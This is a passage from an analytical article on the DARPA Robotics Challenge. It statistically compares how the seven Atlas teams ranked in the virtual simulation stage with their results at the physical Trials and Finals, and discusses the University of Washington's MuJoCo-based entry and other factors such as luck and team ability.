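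The communications link was also harder to work with than at the Trials. A slow connection of 9,600 baud, roughly 10 kilobits a second, stayed open throughout, but the faster connection had blackouts during parts of the course. The slow connection had about a third of the average data rate of the tightest virtual runs. Teams also had unplanned faults. WPI-CMU lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes in an area that should have had full communications, and the clock kept running. ViGIR's data backed up between the robot and its field computer, a problem it had not seen at the rehearsal, and the team suspected interference from spectators' phones.

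Each team had two runs, one on each day, and the better one counted. DARPA ranked teams by points and then by time.

| Place | Team | Points out of 8 | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KAIST | 8 | 44:28 |
| 2 | IHMC Robotics (Atlas) | 8 | 50:26 |
| 3 | Tartan Rescue | 8 | 55:15 |
| 4 | NimbRo Rescue | 7 | 34:00 |
| 5 | RoboSimian | 7 | 47:59 |
| 6 | MIT (Atlas) | 7 | 50:25 |
| 7 | WPI-CMU (Atlas) | 7 | 56:06 |
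| 8 | DRC-Hubo at UNLV | 6 | 57:41 |
| 9 | TRACLabs (Atlas) | 5 | 49:00 |
| 10 | AIST-NEDO | 5 | 52:30 |
| 11 | NEDO-JSK | 4 | 58:39 |
| 12 | SNU | 4 | 59:33 |
| 13 | THOR | 3 | 27:47 |
| 14 | HRP2-Tokyo | 3 | 30:06 |
| 15 | ROBOTIS | 3 | 30:23 |
| 16 | ViGIR (Atlas) | 3 | 48:49 |
| 17 | WALK-MAN | 2 | 36:35 |
| 18 | TROOPER (Atlas) | 2 | 42:32 |
| 19 | Hector | 1 | 2:44 |
| 20 | Valor | 0 | 0:00 |
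| 21 | AERO | 0 | 0:00 |
| 22 | Grit | 0 | 0:00 |
| 23 | HKU (Atlas) | 0 | 0:00 |

MIT and WPI-CMU scored the same number of points in the Finals and were ranked by time. Their times are a poor guide to which team had the more capable robot, because WPI-CMU had deliberately aimed for points rather than speed. A comparison of the Finals with the virtual stage should arguably treat the two teams as tied.

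Counting only the better run also favours teams that succeed occasionally over teams that succeed consistently. A robot with an even chance of completing the course on each run has a 75 per cent chance of completing it at least once in two runs, which is enough for full marks. The virtual stage added up the scores from all five runs of a task, so a team that failed half the time would have lost about half its points. Tartan Rescue took third place with one perfect run, although its other run went badly.

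On a single course, an early failure also leaves less time for later tasks. On the second day, ViGIR's operators hit a barrier with the vehicle, then drove the course successfully and took their planned reset. The robot later fell at the door. The three resets took 30 of the 60 minutes, and the run ended with two points. At the Trials, trouble with the vehicle would not have reduced the time available for the valves.

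### Falls and their causes

After the Finals, Atkeson and colleagues, members of the WPI-CMU team, asked the teams what had gone wrong and why, and reviewed the videos. Because reporting was voluntary, their account is fuller for some teams than for others. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up by itself. Some robots with wheels or tracks also had trouble staying upright. AERO's robot and Tartan Rescue's CHIMP fell, and those of KAIST and NimbRo came close.

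Atkeson and colleagues found that the six highest-placed teams all made serious operator errors, each of which led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. They found no sign that any robot fell because it was moving too fast, so hurrying seems to have affected the operators more than the robots. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU also had software bugs that caused falls or poorer performance, despite extensive testing in simulation and on replicas of the course.

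The reports on individual Atlas teams show how differently falls could affect a score:

- **IHMC** fell on the stairs on the first day, partly because of a software bug. On the second day, it completed all eight tasks and then fell while celebrating, which cost it nothing.
- **MIT** fell while leaving the vehicle and lost the use of the robot's right arm, which the team had planned to use for almost all the handling tasks. The software switched to the left arm, but cutting the wall needed both. This was still the team's best run.
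- **ViGIR** fell twice at the door on the second day. The first time, the robot's hydraulic pump shut down. The second fall probably resulted from damage in the first.
- **WPI-CMU** had no falls and no resets, and performed much the same on both days. In Atkeson, Babu and colleagues (2015), in *No Falls, No Resets*, the team credits software that detected trouble and stopped the robot so that an operator could step in.

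Teams knew that a fall could damage their robots. IHMC and WPI-CMU skipped most of the tasks at the rehearsal because they could not use safety lines there, and ViGIR practised only the driving. Some robots therefore attempted parts of the course for the first time during a scored run.

Atkeson and colleagues argue that a robot is useless in a disaster if people have to go in and rescue it. Among the teams that attempted every task, they judged that only WPI-CMU and Tartan Rescue would have been useful, or perhaps even survived, over both days. Their own team was among those they judged, but the criterion is reasonable for a nuclear accident. KAIST and IHMC, which finished first and second, failed by that standard.

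### Three different tests

| | Virtual stage | Trials | Finals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 3, scored separately | 8, scored separately | 8 on one course |
| Attempts | 5 at each task, all counted | 1 at each task | 2 runs of the course, better one counted |
| Maximum score | 60 | 32 | 8 |
| Time limit | 30 minutes a run | 30 minutes a task | About 60 minutes for everything |
| Operator's link | 500-millisecond round trip, with a data limit for each run | Alternating between better and worse every minute | 9,600 baud throughout, with blackouts in the faster link |
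| Cost of a fall | Mainly lost time | Lost time and possibly the bonus point; safety line | Possible damage, and ten minutes for a reset |
| Robot | Simulated Atlas | Atlas on a cable | Rebuilt Atlas on battery power |
| Months since previous stage | 8 (from the programme's start) | 6 | 18 |

The Finals also shared fewer tasks with the virtual competition than the first physical event did. They included driving, rough ground and a valve, but not the hose task, which had given IHMC more than half of its virtual lead over ViGIR.

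## Comparing the virtual and physical rankings

Despite these differences, the seven Atlas teams finished in much the same order each time. The rank correlation (1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship) is 0.83 between the virtual stage and the Trials, and 0.95 between the virtual stage and the Finals. With only seven teams, however, a much weaker relationship could easily have produced the 0.83 correlation.

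In July 2013 Robohub expected the Trials to be "a good demonstrator of the success of the simulator approach". Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the virtual and physical scores since then. The figures below are original calculations from DARPA's published results for each event.

### The paired scores

| Team | Virtual (of 60) | Place | Trials (of 32) | Place | Finals (of 8) | Place |
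|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 52 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| WPI | 39 | 2 | 11 | 3.5 | 7 | 2.5 |
| MIT | 34 | 3 | 16 | 2 | 7 | 2.5 |
| TRACLabs | 30 | 4 | 11 | 3.5 | 5 | 4 |
| ViGIR | 27 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| HKU | 25 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| TROOPER | 24 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The places are among these seven teams only, and teams with equal points each get the average of their places. WPI is the Worcester team, which competed as WRECS and later as WPI-CMU. HKU grew out of two virtual entries, Team K with 25 points and Case Western with 23, and the table uses the higher score.

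The top four teams in the simulator were also the top four at both physical events, so teams changed places only within the top four or the bottom three. If two rankings of seven teams were unrelated, they would have the same top four only one time in 35. That figure slightly overstates the evidence for a relationship, because the line between fourth and fifth place was chosen after seeing the results.

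DARPA's cut-off for awarding a robot predicted physical results less well. ViGIR finished above it and TROOPER below, but ViGIR beat TROOPER by one point at one physical event and lost by one point at another.

### Four measures of agreement

Spearman's correlation, ρ, compares places and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

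where n is the number of teams and d is the difference between a team's two places. From the virtual stage to the Trials, the differences in the order of the table are 0, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 1 and 2. Their squares add up to 9.5, so ρ = 1 − 57/336 = 0.830. The tie between WPI and TRACLabs makes this formula slightly inexact. The full method, which applies Pearson's formula (below) to the places, gives 0.829. The other Spearman figures in this comparison use the full method.

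Kendall's correlation counts pairs of teams. Seven teams make 21 pairs. The virtual stage and the Trials put 17 of them in the same order and three in opposite orders, and one pair tied at the Trials. The three reversals are MIT overtaking WPI, and TROOPER overtaking both ViGIR and HKU. The version that allows for ties, tau-b, is

τ = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂)),

where C is the number of pairs in the same order, D the number in opposite orders, N the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ the numbers of tied pairs in each event. Here τ = (17 − 3) / √(21 × 20) = 0.68. Kendall's figure is usually lower than Spearman's for the same data, so the two should not be compared with each other.

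Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how closely they follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

In this formula, x is a team's virtual score, y is its Trials score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, 33 and 11.14. The numerator is 276 and the two sums in the denominator are 588 and 182.9, so r = 276 / √(588 × 182.9) = 0.84. IHMC was 19 points above average in the simulator and 8.86 above average at the Trials. The product of these differences is 168, so this one team accounts for 61 per cent of the numerator.

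Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. Each team's violation is the largest gap in real scores between it and any rival that the simulation wrongly ranked above or below it. A team with no such rivals gets zero. MMRV is the average of these violations, so a perfect ranking scores 0.

| Team | Worst mistake involving the team | Gap in Trials points |
|---|---|---|
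| IHMC | None | 0 |
| WPI | Placed above MIT | 5 |
| MIT | Placed below WPI | 5 |
| TRACLabs | None | 0 |
| ViGIR | Placed above TROOPER | 1 |
| HKU | Placed above TROOPER | 6 |
| TROOPER | Placed below HKU | 6 |

The gaps add up to 23, an average of 3.3 points per team. Dividing this average by the maximum score of 32 gives an MMRV of 0.10. A completely reversed virtual ranking would have given 0.39. The largest mistake was ranking HKU above TROOPER, and the two teams were only one point apart in the simulator.

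Researchers now use the same measures to check simulators against real robots. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) reports an average Pearson correlation of 0.911 and an average MMRV of 0.018 for trained programs that control robot arms. The researchers ran the same programs on matching tasks in simulation and reality, whereas in the DARPA challenge both the tasks and the teams' software changed between the virtual and physical rounds.

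### What seven teams can establish

A permutation test shows how easily this much agreement could arise by chance. If virtual scores had nothing to do with Trials scores, any team could have ended up with any of the seven Trials results, which allows 5,040 arrangements. Of these, 70 (1.4 per cent) produce a Spearman correlation at least as high as the real one. Including negative correlations at least as strong doubles the share to 2.8 per cent. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test only addresses whether there is any relationship, and a simulator meant to stand in for a robot needs a strong one.

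The strength of the relationship is much less certain. A common approximation, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is easier to estimate:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)).

For ρ = 0.829, z is 1.18. Its standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.5 for seven teams. A margin of 1.96 standard errors either side puts z between 0.20 and 2.16, which converts to a 95 per cent interval of 0.20 to 0.97 for the correlation. The virtual ranking would be almost useless for choosing between two teams if the true correlation were 0.20, and nearly as good as holding the physical event if it were 0.97. DARPA would have needed about 40 teams with Atlas robots to raise the lower end of the interval to 0.7 with the same correlation.

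Even this interval is rough, because the approximation works poorly for such small groups. The calculation also assumes that the seven teams are a random sample, but DARPA chose them largely by their virtual scores, and that selection can distort the correlation between virtual and physical results.

Luck within each event can also weaken the correlation. *Simulation leagues* (2014), a study of the simulated football tournaments at RoboCup, an international robotics competition, found that final rankings differ from the teams' true order by an amount that depends on the format. IHMC's and ViGIR's run-by-run scores in the virtual stage suggest that chance contributed a variance of about 6.5 to 12.5 to a team's total. The variance between the seven totals is 98, so luck may account for 7 to 13 per cent of it. Even if the skill behind the virtual scores had completely determined the Trials scores,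 that much luck would on average reduce Pearson's correlation to between 0.93 and 0.97. Luck at the Trials, where each team had one attempt at each task, would lower it further.

### How far the result depends on particular teams

| Teams compared | Spearman, virtual and Trials | Pearson, virtual and Trials | Spearman, virtual and Finals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Without IHMC | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
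| Without HKU | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| HKU given Case Western's 23 points | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| JPL added, with its own robot | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The correlation depends most on IHMC. Without it, six teams at the Trials remain, and a Spearman correlation at least as high as theirs would arise by chance in 6 per cent of arrangements, or 12 per cent counting equally strong negative correlations. The evidence for any relationship among those six teams is therefore fairly weak.

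IHMC's result still belongs in the comparison because it closely fits the pattern of the other six teams. A straight line fitted to their scores predicts 20.3 points for IHMC at the Trials, and IHMC scored 20. The simulator scores clearly distinguished one outstanding team, but the evidence that they could rank the rest depends on a handful of close scores.

The choice of virtual score for HKU has a surprisingly large effect. Replacing Team K's score with Case Western's lowers HKU's virtual total by only two points, but that is enough to put it below TROOPER. This removes one of the three reversals, raises the correlation to 0.90 and cuts MMRV by about half, to 0.05. There is no good way to decide which parent team better represents the merged one. Leaving HKU out avoids the choice and barely changes the Trials result.

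The tie between WPI and TRACLabs matters less. *A Coordinated Control Architecture for Disaster Response Robots* (Hart, Rynderman and colleagues, 2016) reports that TRACLabs finished sixth of 16 at the Trials, which places it ahead of WPI despite their equal points. Using that order lowers the correlation from 0.83 to 0.79. Leaving out each of the seven teams in turn gives correlations between 0.72 and 0.90, so the positive relationship doesn't depend on any single team.

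### The virtual stage and the Finals

The virtual ranking matched the ranking at the Finals, two years later, even more closely. Only HKU and TROOPER, which were one point apart in the simulator, finished in the reverse order.

| Measure | Virtual and Trials | Virtual and Finals | Trials and Finals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Pearson | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
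| MMRV | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

These figures use points alone, so MIT and WPI-CMU tie at the Finals. MMRV measures score gaps as a share of the maximum score at the later event. Only eight of the 5,040 possible arrangements would match the virtual and Finals rankings at least this closely. Fisher's approximation gives an interval of 0.72 to 0.99 for the correlation.

For these seven teams, the Trials had no clear advantage over the virtual stage in predicting the Finals, even though they used real robots and took place six months after the virtual stage. On points alone, the virtual stage has the higher Spearman correlation with the Finals, 0.95 against 0.94. If time breaks the tie between MIT and WPI-CMU, as it did in the official standings, the correlation drops to 0.93 for the virtual stage and rises to 0.95 for the Trials. The Trials lead by more on Pearson's correlation, but differences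 of this size mean little with seven teams.

The virtual stage's results correlated more strongly with the Finals than with the Trials, but the difference is not good evidence that the virtual stage predicted the Finals better. It came from a few small changes in the standings: WPI drew level with MIT and moved ahead of TRACLabs, and ViGIR moved one point ahead of TROOPER. The intervals for the two correlations also overlap widely.

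Only the better run counted at the Finals, so totals over both days would make a fairer comparison with the virtual stage. These totals are available for three teams. IHMC scored seven and then eight, for a total of 15, according to its report to DARPA. WPI-CMU's total was 14, according to Atkeson and colleagues. ViGIR scored three in its better run and two in the other, for a total of 5. The three teams' virtual scores were in the same order, at 52, 39 and 27.

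The Trials predicted the Finals less well for teams with robots other than Atlas. KAIST, THOR and ViGIR all scored eight points at the Trials. At the Finals, THOR and ViGIR scored three each, while KAIST scored eight and won. If one Atlas team had risen in rank as KAIST did, every correlation with the Finals would have been considerably lower. With so few teams, it may be partly luck that none did.

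### Forecasting points

The virtual scores can also be used to forecast Trials points. The straight line that best fits the seven teams is

Trials score = 11.1 + 0.47 × (virtual score − 33).

Each additional virtual point is associated with about half a point more at the Trials. A fair test of this forecast requires fitting the line to six teams, predicting the seventh team's score, and repeating this for each team. These predictions are off by 2.8 points on average. Using the average of the other six teams as the prediction gives an average error of 4.6 points, so using the virtual scores reduces the error by a little over a third.

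The line's largest errors are for HKU, which scored 3 points against a prediction of nearly 9, and MIT, which scored 16 against a prediction of 11. One point decided the last funded place, so a typical error of almost 3 points could easily change who qualified.

Nobody could have drawn this line in June 2013, because it depends on the Trials results. The obvious alternative, assuming that teams would earn the same share of the available points on hardware as in the simulator, would have overestimated all seven teams' scores, by two points for MIT and more than ten for HKU. On average, the teams earned 55 per cent of the points in the simulator and 35 per cent at the Trials.

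The average score at the Finals was 57 per cent, close to the virtual figure, but individual teams' scores changed a lot in both directions. MIT rose from 57 per cent of the virtual points to 88 per cent at the Finals, and HKU fell from 42 per cent to zero.

### Comparing matching tasks

If the virtual stage measured skills specific to its three tasks, it should predict performance on the matching tasks at the Trials better than on the others. Five Atlas teams have complete task records.

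| Team | Virtual total | Trials points on vehicle, terrain and hose | Trials points on the other five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 52 | 8 | 12 |
| WPI | 39 | 5 | 6 |
| MIT | 34 | 5 | 11 |
| TRACLabs | 30 | 3 | 8 |
| HKU | 25 | 1 | 2 |

The Spearman correlation with the virtual total is 0.97 for the matching tasks and 0.70 for the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but it comes entirely from WPI, which scored nothing on the door, debris or wall. In addition, 14 of the 120 possible arrangements of five teams would give a correlation of 0.70 or more by chance. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that the simulator tested particular skills as well as general ability.

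Only IHMC and ViGIR published their virtual results by task, so even fewer teams can be compared on the same task at both events. On the hose task, IHMC earned 19 of 20 points in the virtual competition and ViGIR earned six. At the Trials, IHMC earned all four points and ViGIR earned two. IHMC outscored ViGIR at both events, and its nearly perfect virtual performance appears to have carried over to the physical robot.

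In its laboratory, however, IHMC had threaded the real hose onto the spigot only once before the Trials and had failed numerous times, according to its report to DARPA. The team expected two points and called the four it received a pleasant surprise. In the simulator, the robot had earned full marks for the task in four of five runs, helped by Gazebo's ready-made joint. A buyer who used those runs to estimate how often the real robot would succeed would have been badly misled, and the single run at the Trials would have seemed to confirm the wrong estimate.

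Practice on the real robot gave IHMC a much better forecast. The team expected four points each on the wall, door, valves and terrain, one on the debris and two on the hose, for a total of 19. It scored 20. Among these tasks, the forecast was wrong only for the hose and the valves. On the valves, the robot's knee collapsed because the operators forgot to make it stand up before walking. IHMC had never attempted the ladder and scored nothing there. One team's forecast is weak evidence, but it was available before the event and predicted the points for each task.

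The walking scores allow little comparison because several teams earned nearly full marks in the simulator. On the physical terrain at the Trials, where robots had to cross slanted ramps, cinder blocks and steps with angled tops, Atlas teams with complete records earned between one and four points.

Driving produced the least useful comparison, even though it accounted for 13 of IHMC's 52 virtual points. IHMC drove the full virtual course in its last three driving runs, but its plan for the Trials never included driving. The team judged the task too complex and costly to prepare in the time available and had no practice course for it. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* reports that only four of the 16 teams scored any driving points at the Trials.

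The Trials also left out getting into the vehicle, which IHMC had found the hardest part in the simulator. By the Finals, IHMC was driving successfully, but the real Atlas was too big for the driver's seat, so IHMC put it on the passenger side, as the other Atlas teams did. IHMC also added a handle to the steering wheel, a second accelerator pedal worked by hydraulics, and a step for climbing out.

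## What else could explain the agreement

The agreement between the virtual ranking and both physical rankings doesn't show that Gazebo simulated Atlas accurately. DARPA decided who received a robot, gave some teams more money than others, and scored each team's operators together with its software. Any of these could have produced or distorted the correlation. The hardest alternative to rule out is that generally more capable teams did better both in simulation and on physical robots.

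### The teams that never received an Atlas

Of the 22 teams that scored in the virtual stage in June 2013, 13 finished below ninth place and never ran a real Atlas. Some of them might have done well with one, but nobody can tell how many were wrongly rejected.

Educational researchers have the same difficulty with entrance exams, because they can't observe how rejected applicants would have done. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, use the psychologist Cyril Burt's phrase "time-honoured fallacy" to describe judging an exam by how well it ranks the people who passed. They praise a study of learner drivers that avoided the problem by letting people who failed the theory test take the practical test anyway.

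DARPA did something similar by accident when JPL withdrew and TROOPER and HKU got in from just below the cut-off. TROOPER did about as well on hardware as ViGIR, the lowest-ranked team above the cut-off. But these two entries are weak evidence about the 13 teams further down.

Selection can also change the correlation among the teams that remain. Usually it lowers it. When everyone left in the comparison has a similar test score, luck and other differences account for more of the later results, and the trend is harder to see. This effect is called range restriction. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction, due to the psychologist Robert Thorndike:

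ρ = (S/s) r / √(1 + r²(S²/s² − 1)).

Here r is the correlation in the selected group, s is the standard deviation of that group's test scores, S is the standard deviation for all applicants, and ρ is the estimated correlation for all applicants. If r is 0.5 and S is twice s, then ρ = 1 / √1.75 ≈ 0.76, so the exam may be a better predictor than the correlation among admitted applicants suggests.

For the seven Atlas teams, r is 0.84 and s is 9.9 points. DARPA published only nine scores, so S is unknown. But each of the other 13 teams must have scored between 1 and 23, which is enough to set limits on the answer.

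| Assumed scores of the other 13 teams | Standard deviation of all 22 | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 16.3 | 0.93 |
| Evenly spread from 1 to 22 | 12.6 | 0.89 |
| All 20 | 8.1 | 0.79 |
| All 23 | 7.1 | 0.75 |

In the last two rows, the correction lowers the correlation. IHMC's 52 points give the seven selected teams an unusually wide spread, so if the 13 teams below them had similar scores, the full field would be less spread out than the selected group. The usual advice that selection hides a stronger correlation may therefore not apply here.

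The correction also assumes that the same straight line, with the same scatter around it, fits both selected and rejected teams. That can't be quite true, because the line fitted to the seven teams predicts a negative Trials score for any team with fewer than about nine virtual points, and no team can score below zero.

It would be a more serious problem if some teams did badly in the simulator for reasons that would not have mattered on hardware. The correlation across all 22 teams would then be weaker than it looks, and no formula applied to the seven remaining teams could reveal this. The University of Washington may have done badly for such reasons.

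### The University of Washington's entry

The Washington team, led by Emanuel Todorov, finished outside the top nine. Its software used model-predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly simulates possible movements a short time ahead, starts the most promising one, and plans again from the robot's new position. Gazebo was too slow and unstable for this, so the team rebuilt Atlas and the task objects in its own physics engine, MuJoCo, and used it to plan movements for the robot in Gazebo.

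Erez, Lowrey and colleagues, in *An integrated system for real-time Model Predictive Control of humanoid robots*, describe the planning cycle:

1. Starting from the latest estimate of the robot's position and speed, simulate the current plan half a second ahead in 16 steps.
2. Calculate how small changes at each step would alter the movement, using a separate processor core for each step.
3. Work backwards from the end of the plan to find better joint torques.
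4. Try the improvement at several strengths and keep the best.

A cycle took about 30 milliseconds. The best plan was the one with the lowest total cost, and the cost at each step was

ℓ(x, u) = Σ wₖ fₖ(rₖ(x, u)),

where x is the state of the robot and u is the joint torques. Each r measures something that should be small, such as the distance from a hand to its target. The function f turns that measurement into a single number, and w sets its importance. To switch from standing to walking, the operator chose a different cost from a menu. Three people wrote and tuned all the costs in about three weeks.

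The method depended on knowing where the robot was. The software added up accelerometer readings 1,000 times a second to estimate speed and position, and it limited the resulting drift by assuming that feet on the ground do not slide. When the robot moved quickly, Gazebo produced false spikes in those readings, far larger than the specified noise. The simulated feet also slid slowly when friction should have held them in place. The software sometimes detected a slip that had not happened, and its attempt to correct it disturbed the robot's balance.

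Filtering didn't help, because real impacts also cause spikes. The University of Washington team's final report, *Symbiotic Optimization of Behavior* (2015), says the team discovered the fault on the first day of the competition, too late to ask for a repair.

The report also cites a lack of time as a cause. Team members preferred MuJoCo and put off moving to Gazebo until the last minute, and the organisers finalised Gazebo late. One member compared the team's work to building a 3D printer when the contest had called for model aeroplanes.

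This rejection was arguably wrong. Erez and colleagues expected no such spikes on a physical robot, and according to the final report, the other teams had less trouble because their movements were gentler. If that is right, the virtual stage penalised a control method for a defect in the simulator.

But this is a team's account of its own defeat, and parts of it support the opposite conclusion. Movements that worked in MuJoCo almost always worked in Gazebo too, so the difference between the two physics engines was not the main obstacle. A real Atlas would have caused new problems because its joint sensors, unlike the simulated ones, were not exact. The team acknowledged that it still had to deal with errors in its model of the robot, which it had found affected handling objects more than walking.

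Its approach may also have been poorly suited to the physical events. Todorov told MIT News that the challenge had involved "a lot of teleoperation, a lot of scripted pieces of movement". A team that had focused on automatic control could have lost to well-rehearsed operators in Florida too.

### What became of MuJoCo

MuJoCo later became far more successful than the team's competition entry. Google DeepMind acquired it in 2021, according to *A Survey* (2025), a review of robot simulators. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes it as still widely used for walking and contact-heavy tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that tests in a MuJoCo-based simulator ranked versions of its robot-control models in the same order as tests on real robots.

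Newer simulators have adopted it too. Newton, an open-source physics engine from Disney Research, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, became a Linux Foundation project in 2025 (Linux Foundation, 2025). One of its main solvers is a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, according to NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics*.

Even Gazebo is adding MuJoCo as a physics engine. The Gazebo project management committee (Gazebo PMC, 2026) announced in March 2026 that developers had merged a first version with basic capabilities. The roadmap for the release due in March 2027 lists MuJoCo and describes its handling of contact dynamics as "superior".

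This history supports the team's judgement that it had the better physics engine, but it is much weaker evidence that DARPA should have given the team a robot. DARPA needed software that could operate Atlas within six months, and a good physics engine was only one part of that. More than a decade of later work by other people also contributed a lot to MuJoCo's present standing.

### Money, practice and team ability

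The virtual ranking may have helped cause the physical results it seemed to predict. Robohub's *DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge results* (2013) reports that TROOPER and HKU had to share the funding JPL gave up. They therefore probably had less DARPA money than the teams ranked above them. Both finished among the bottom three Atlas teams at both physical events.

Leaving them out removes most of this difference. For the other five teams, the Spearman correlation between the virtual stage and the Trials is 0.82, almost the same as for all seven, so unequal awards are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. However, five teams is a very small sample, and 8 of the 120 possible arrangements would give a correlation at least this high by chance.

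Team ability is harder to rule out as an explanation. A well-organised team with good engineers and calm operators should do well in almost any robotics contest, even if the simulator is crude. IHMC, which placed highest among the Atlas teams at all three events, prepared in ways that would have helped in any of them.

The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition called the virtual stage partly "a sporting event" and let anyone on the team try out as an operator. Candidates had to run a task many times and show that they could reliably score all four points, and they had to requalify whenever the software changed. No operator handled more than one of the three tasks.

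The team also designed courses harder than DARPA's practice courses. Its driving course had houses that hid barrels, and its walking courses included a narrow canyon full of cinder blocks and four increasingly difficult mud pits. One version of the hose task had a heavier connector and a lower table.

IHMC was just as careful with its software. A server tested every change automatically, and the team saved working versions to go back to if something broke during the competition.

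Operators mattered on other teams too. Tedrake and colleagues report that MIT needed many attempts to insert the hose nozzle, with small manual adjustments at each step. That patience would be equally useful with a physical robot.

If ability were the only link between the two events, the correlation between their scores would equal ability's correlation with the virtual score multiplied by its correlation with the Trials score. To produce the observed 0.84, each would have to be about 0.92 if the two were equal, which is very high. But the data from seven teams are also compatible with a true correlation of only about 0.2, which would require only about 0.45 for each.

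The distinction hardly matters for DARPA's purpose, because a contest that identifies well-run teams is a good way to decide who gets a robot. It matters a lot to a company that wants to test one finished program in simulation and then install it, because the company's robot may have no expert operator and no engineers to fix what the simulator missed.

If the virtual stage mainly measured team quality, a cheaper test without any robot might have predicted the physical results as well. DARPA could have looked at past projects, reviewed each team's code or set a timed programming exercise. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* shows how to check this, by comparing how well a specialised test and a general ability test predict the course scores of 27 conscripts. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison for the robotics teams.

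Before the virtual stage, DARPA had already chosen some software teams to fund on the basis of their proposals. IHMC and the University of Washington both had contracts from September 2012. The virtual stage then separated them by at least 29 points, so it added information to the proposal review. We don't know whether Washington's virtual score correctly predicted how it would have performed with a physical robot, because the team has no Trials score.

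### How luck limits a correlation

Luck usually weakens a correlation, so it is a better explanation for the disagreements between the rankings than for their agreement. The size of the effect depends on each event's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that does not come from luck. The formula is

r = ρ √(Rₓ × Rᵧ),

where r is the correlation that the scores should show on average, ρ is the correlation between the underlying skills, and Rₓ and Rᵧ are the reliabilities of the two events.

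The run-by-run scores of IHMC and ViGIR suggest a reliability of roughly 0.9 for the virtual totals. The reliability of the Trials scores is unknown because teams attempted each task only once. If it was 0.8, the expected correlation would be √(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.85 even if both events measured exactly the same skill, which is almost identical to the 0.84 observed for the seven teams. If it was 0.6, the expected correlation would be 0.73, and the observed correlation would be higher than expected even with a perfect simulator.

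Correcting for luck can easily overstate how well simulation scores predict physical results. Work on university entrance tests, such as *Admission testing for higher education*, distinguishes two corrections. Correcting for luck in both measures estimates how closely the underlying skills are related, while correcting only the later results estimates how useful the test is in practice, because an admissions office has to rely on actual test scores, which include luck. DARPA also had to rely on actual scores, so the second correction applies. With a Trials reliability of 0.8, it would give 0.84 / √0.8 = 0.94, with all the uncertainty of a seven-team sample.

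Luck also matters more among closely matched teams. Without IHMC, the variance of the virtual totals drops from 98 to 33, while the luck in each total stays about the same. Luck could then account for a fifth to more than a third of the variation. Even if the physical event involved no luck, this would limit the correlation to a maximum of between 0.79 and 0.90. The Pearson correlation for the six remaining teams was 0.65, so part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation may come from the scoring rather than the simulator.

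Scores with more possible values can reduce the problem. In a later DARPA simulation contest on assessing casualties, the leading team's six runs ranged only from 359 to 377 points, according to DARPA's *Virtual Competition*. By comparison, IHMC's driving runs in 2013 ranged from 1 to 4.

The same limit applies to current tests of policies, the trained programs that turn a robot's sensor readings into actions. *PolaRiS* (2025) checks its simulations against 20 real attempts per policy in each environment. If one policy's true success rate is 50 per cent and another's is 60 per cent, 20 attempts with each will put the worse one ahead about one time in five. A simulator that ranked the two correctly would then appear to be wrong. Averaging over several environments reduces this error. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics engine with a neural network that predicts the robot's camera images.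 It reports closer agreement with real-world results as its tests cover more varied tasks and surroundings.

### Teams that skipped the virtual stage

SCHAFT won the Trials with 27 points and was the best team on four of the eight tasks, by DARPA's count of points and speed. It had not taken the virtual test, which was for software teams and excluded teams that built their own robots. The virtual test therefore could not have identified the Trials winner, but SCHAFT's win is not evidence against the virtual ranking, because the ranking did not include SCHAFT.

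The Atlas teams averaged 11.1 points at the Trials, against 8.7 for the other nine teams. The virtual stage could have produced this gap by screening out weak teams, but the gap alone does not show that it did.

The 2.5-point gap is too small to support that conclusion, because scores varied so much within each group that the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points. The gap was also small at the Finals, where the Atlas teams averaged 4.6 points and the other 16 teams averaged 3.8, with scores varying widely in both groups.

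Even a large gap would have had several possible causes. The Atlas teams received a working robot from an experienced manufacturer, while the others had to design and build theirs, some at their own expense. A team that scored zero may have had excellent software but a robot that was not ready. But teams with their own robots could choose a body to suit the tasks, which helped SCHAFT on the ladder. To isolate the effect of the virtual stage, DARPA would have had to give Atlas robots to some teams at random.

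JPL's software team finished fifth in the simulator with Atlas. At the Trials, JPL used a different robot, RoboSimian, and scored 14 points, which would have placed it third among the Atlas teams. An accurate simulation of Atlas can't explain a good result with a different robot. Good engineers are a more likely explanation, although JPL had merged two teams by the Trials, and the group that built RoboSimian might have done just as well without the other.

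## What carried over from simulation to the real Atlas

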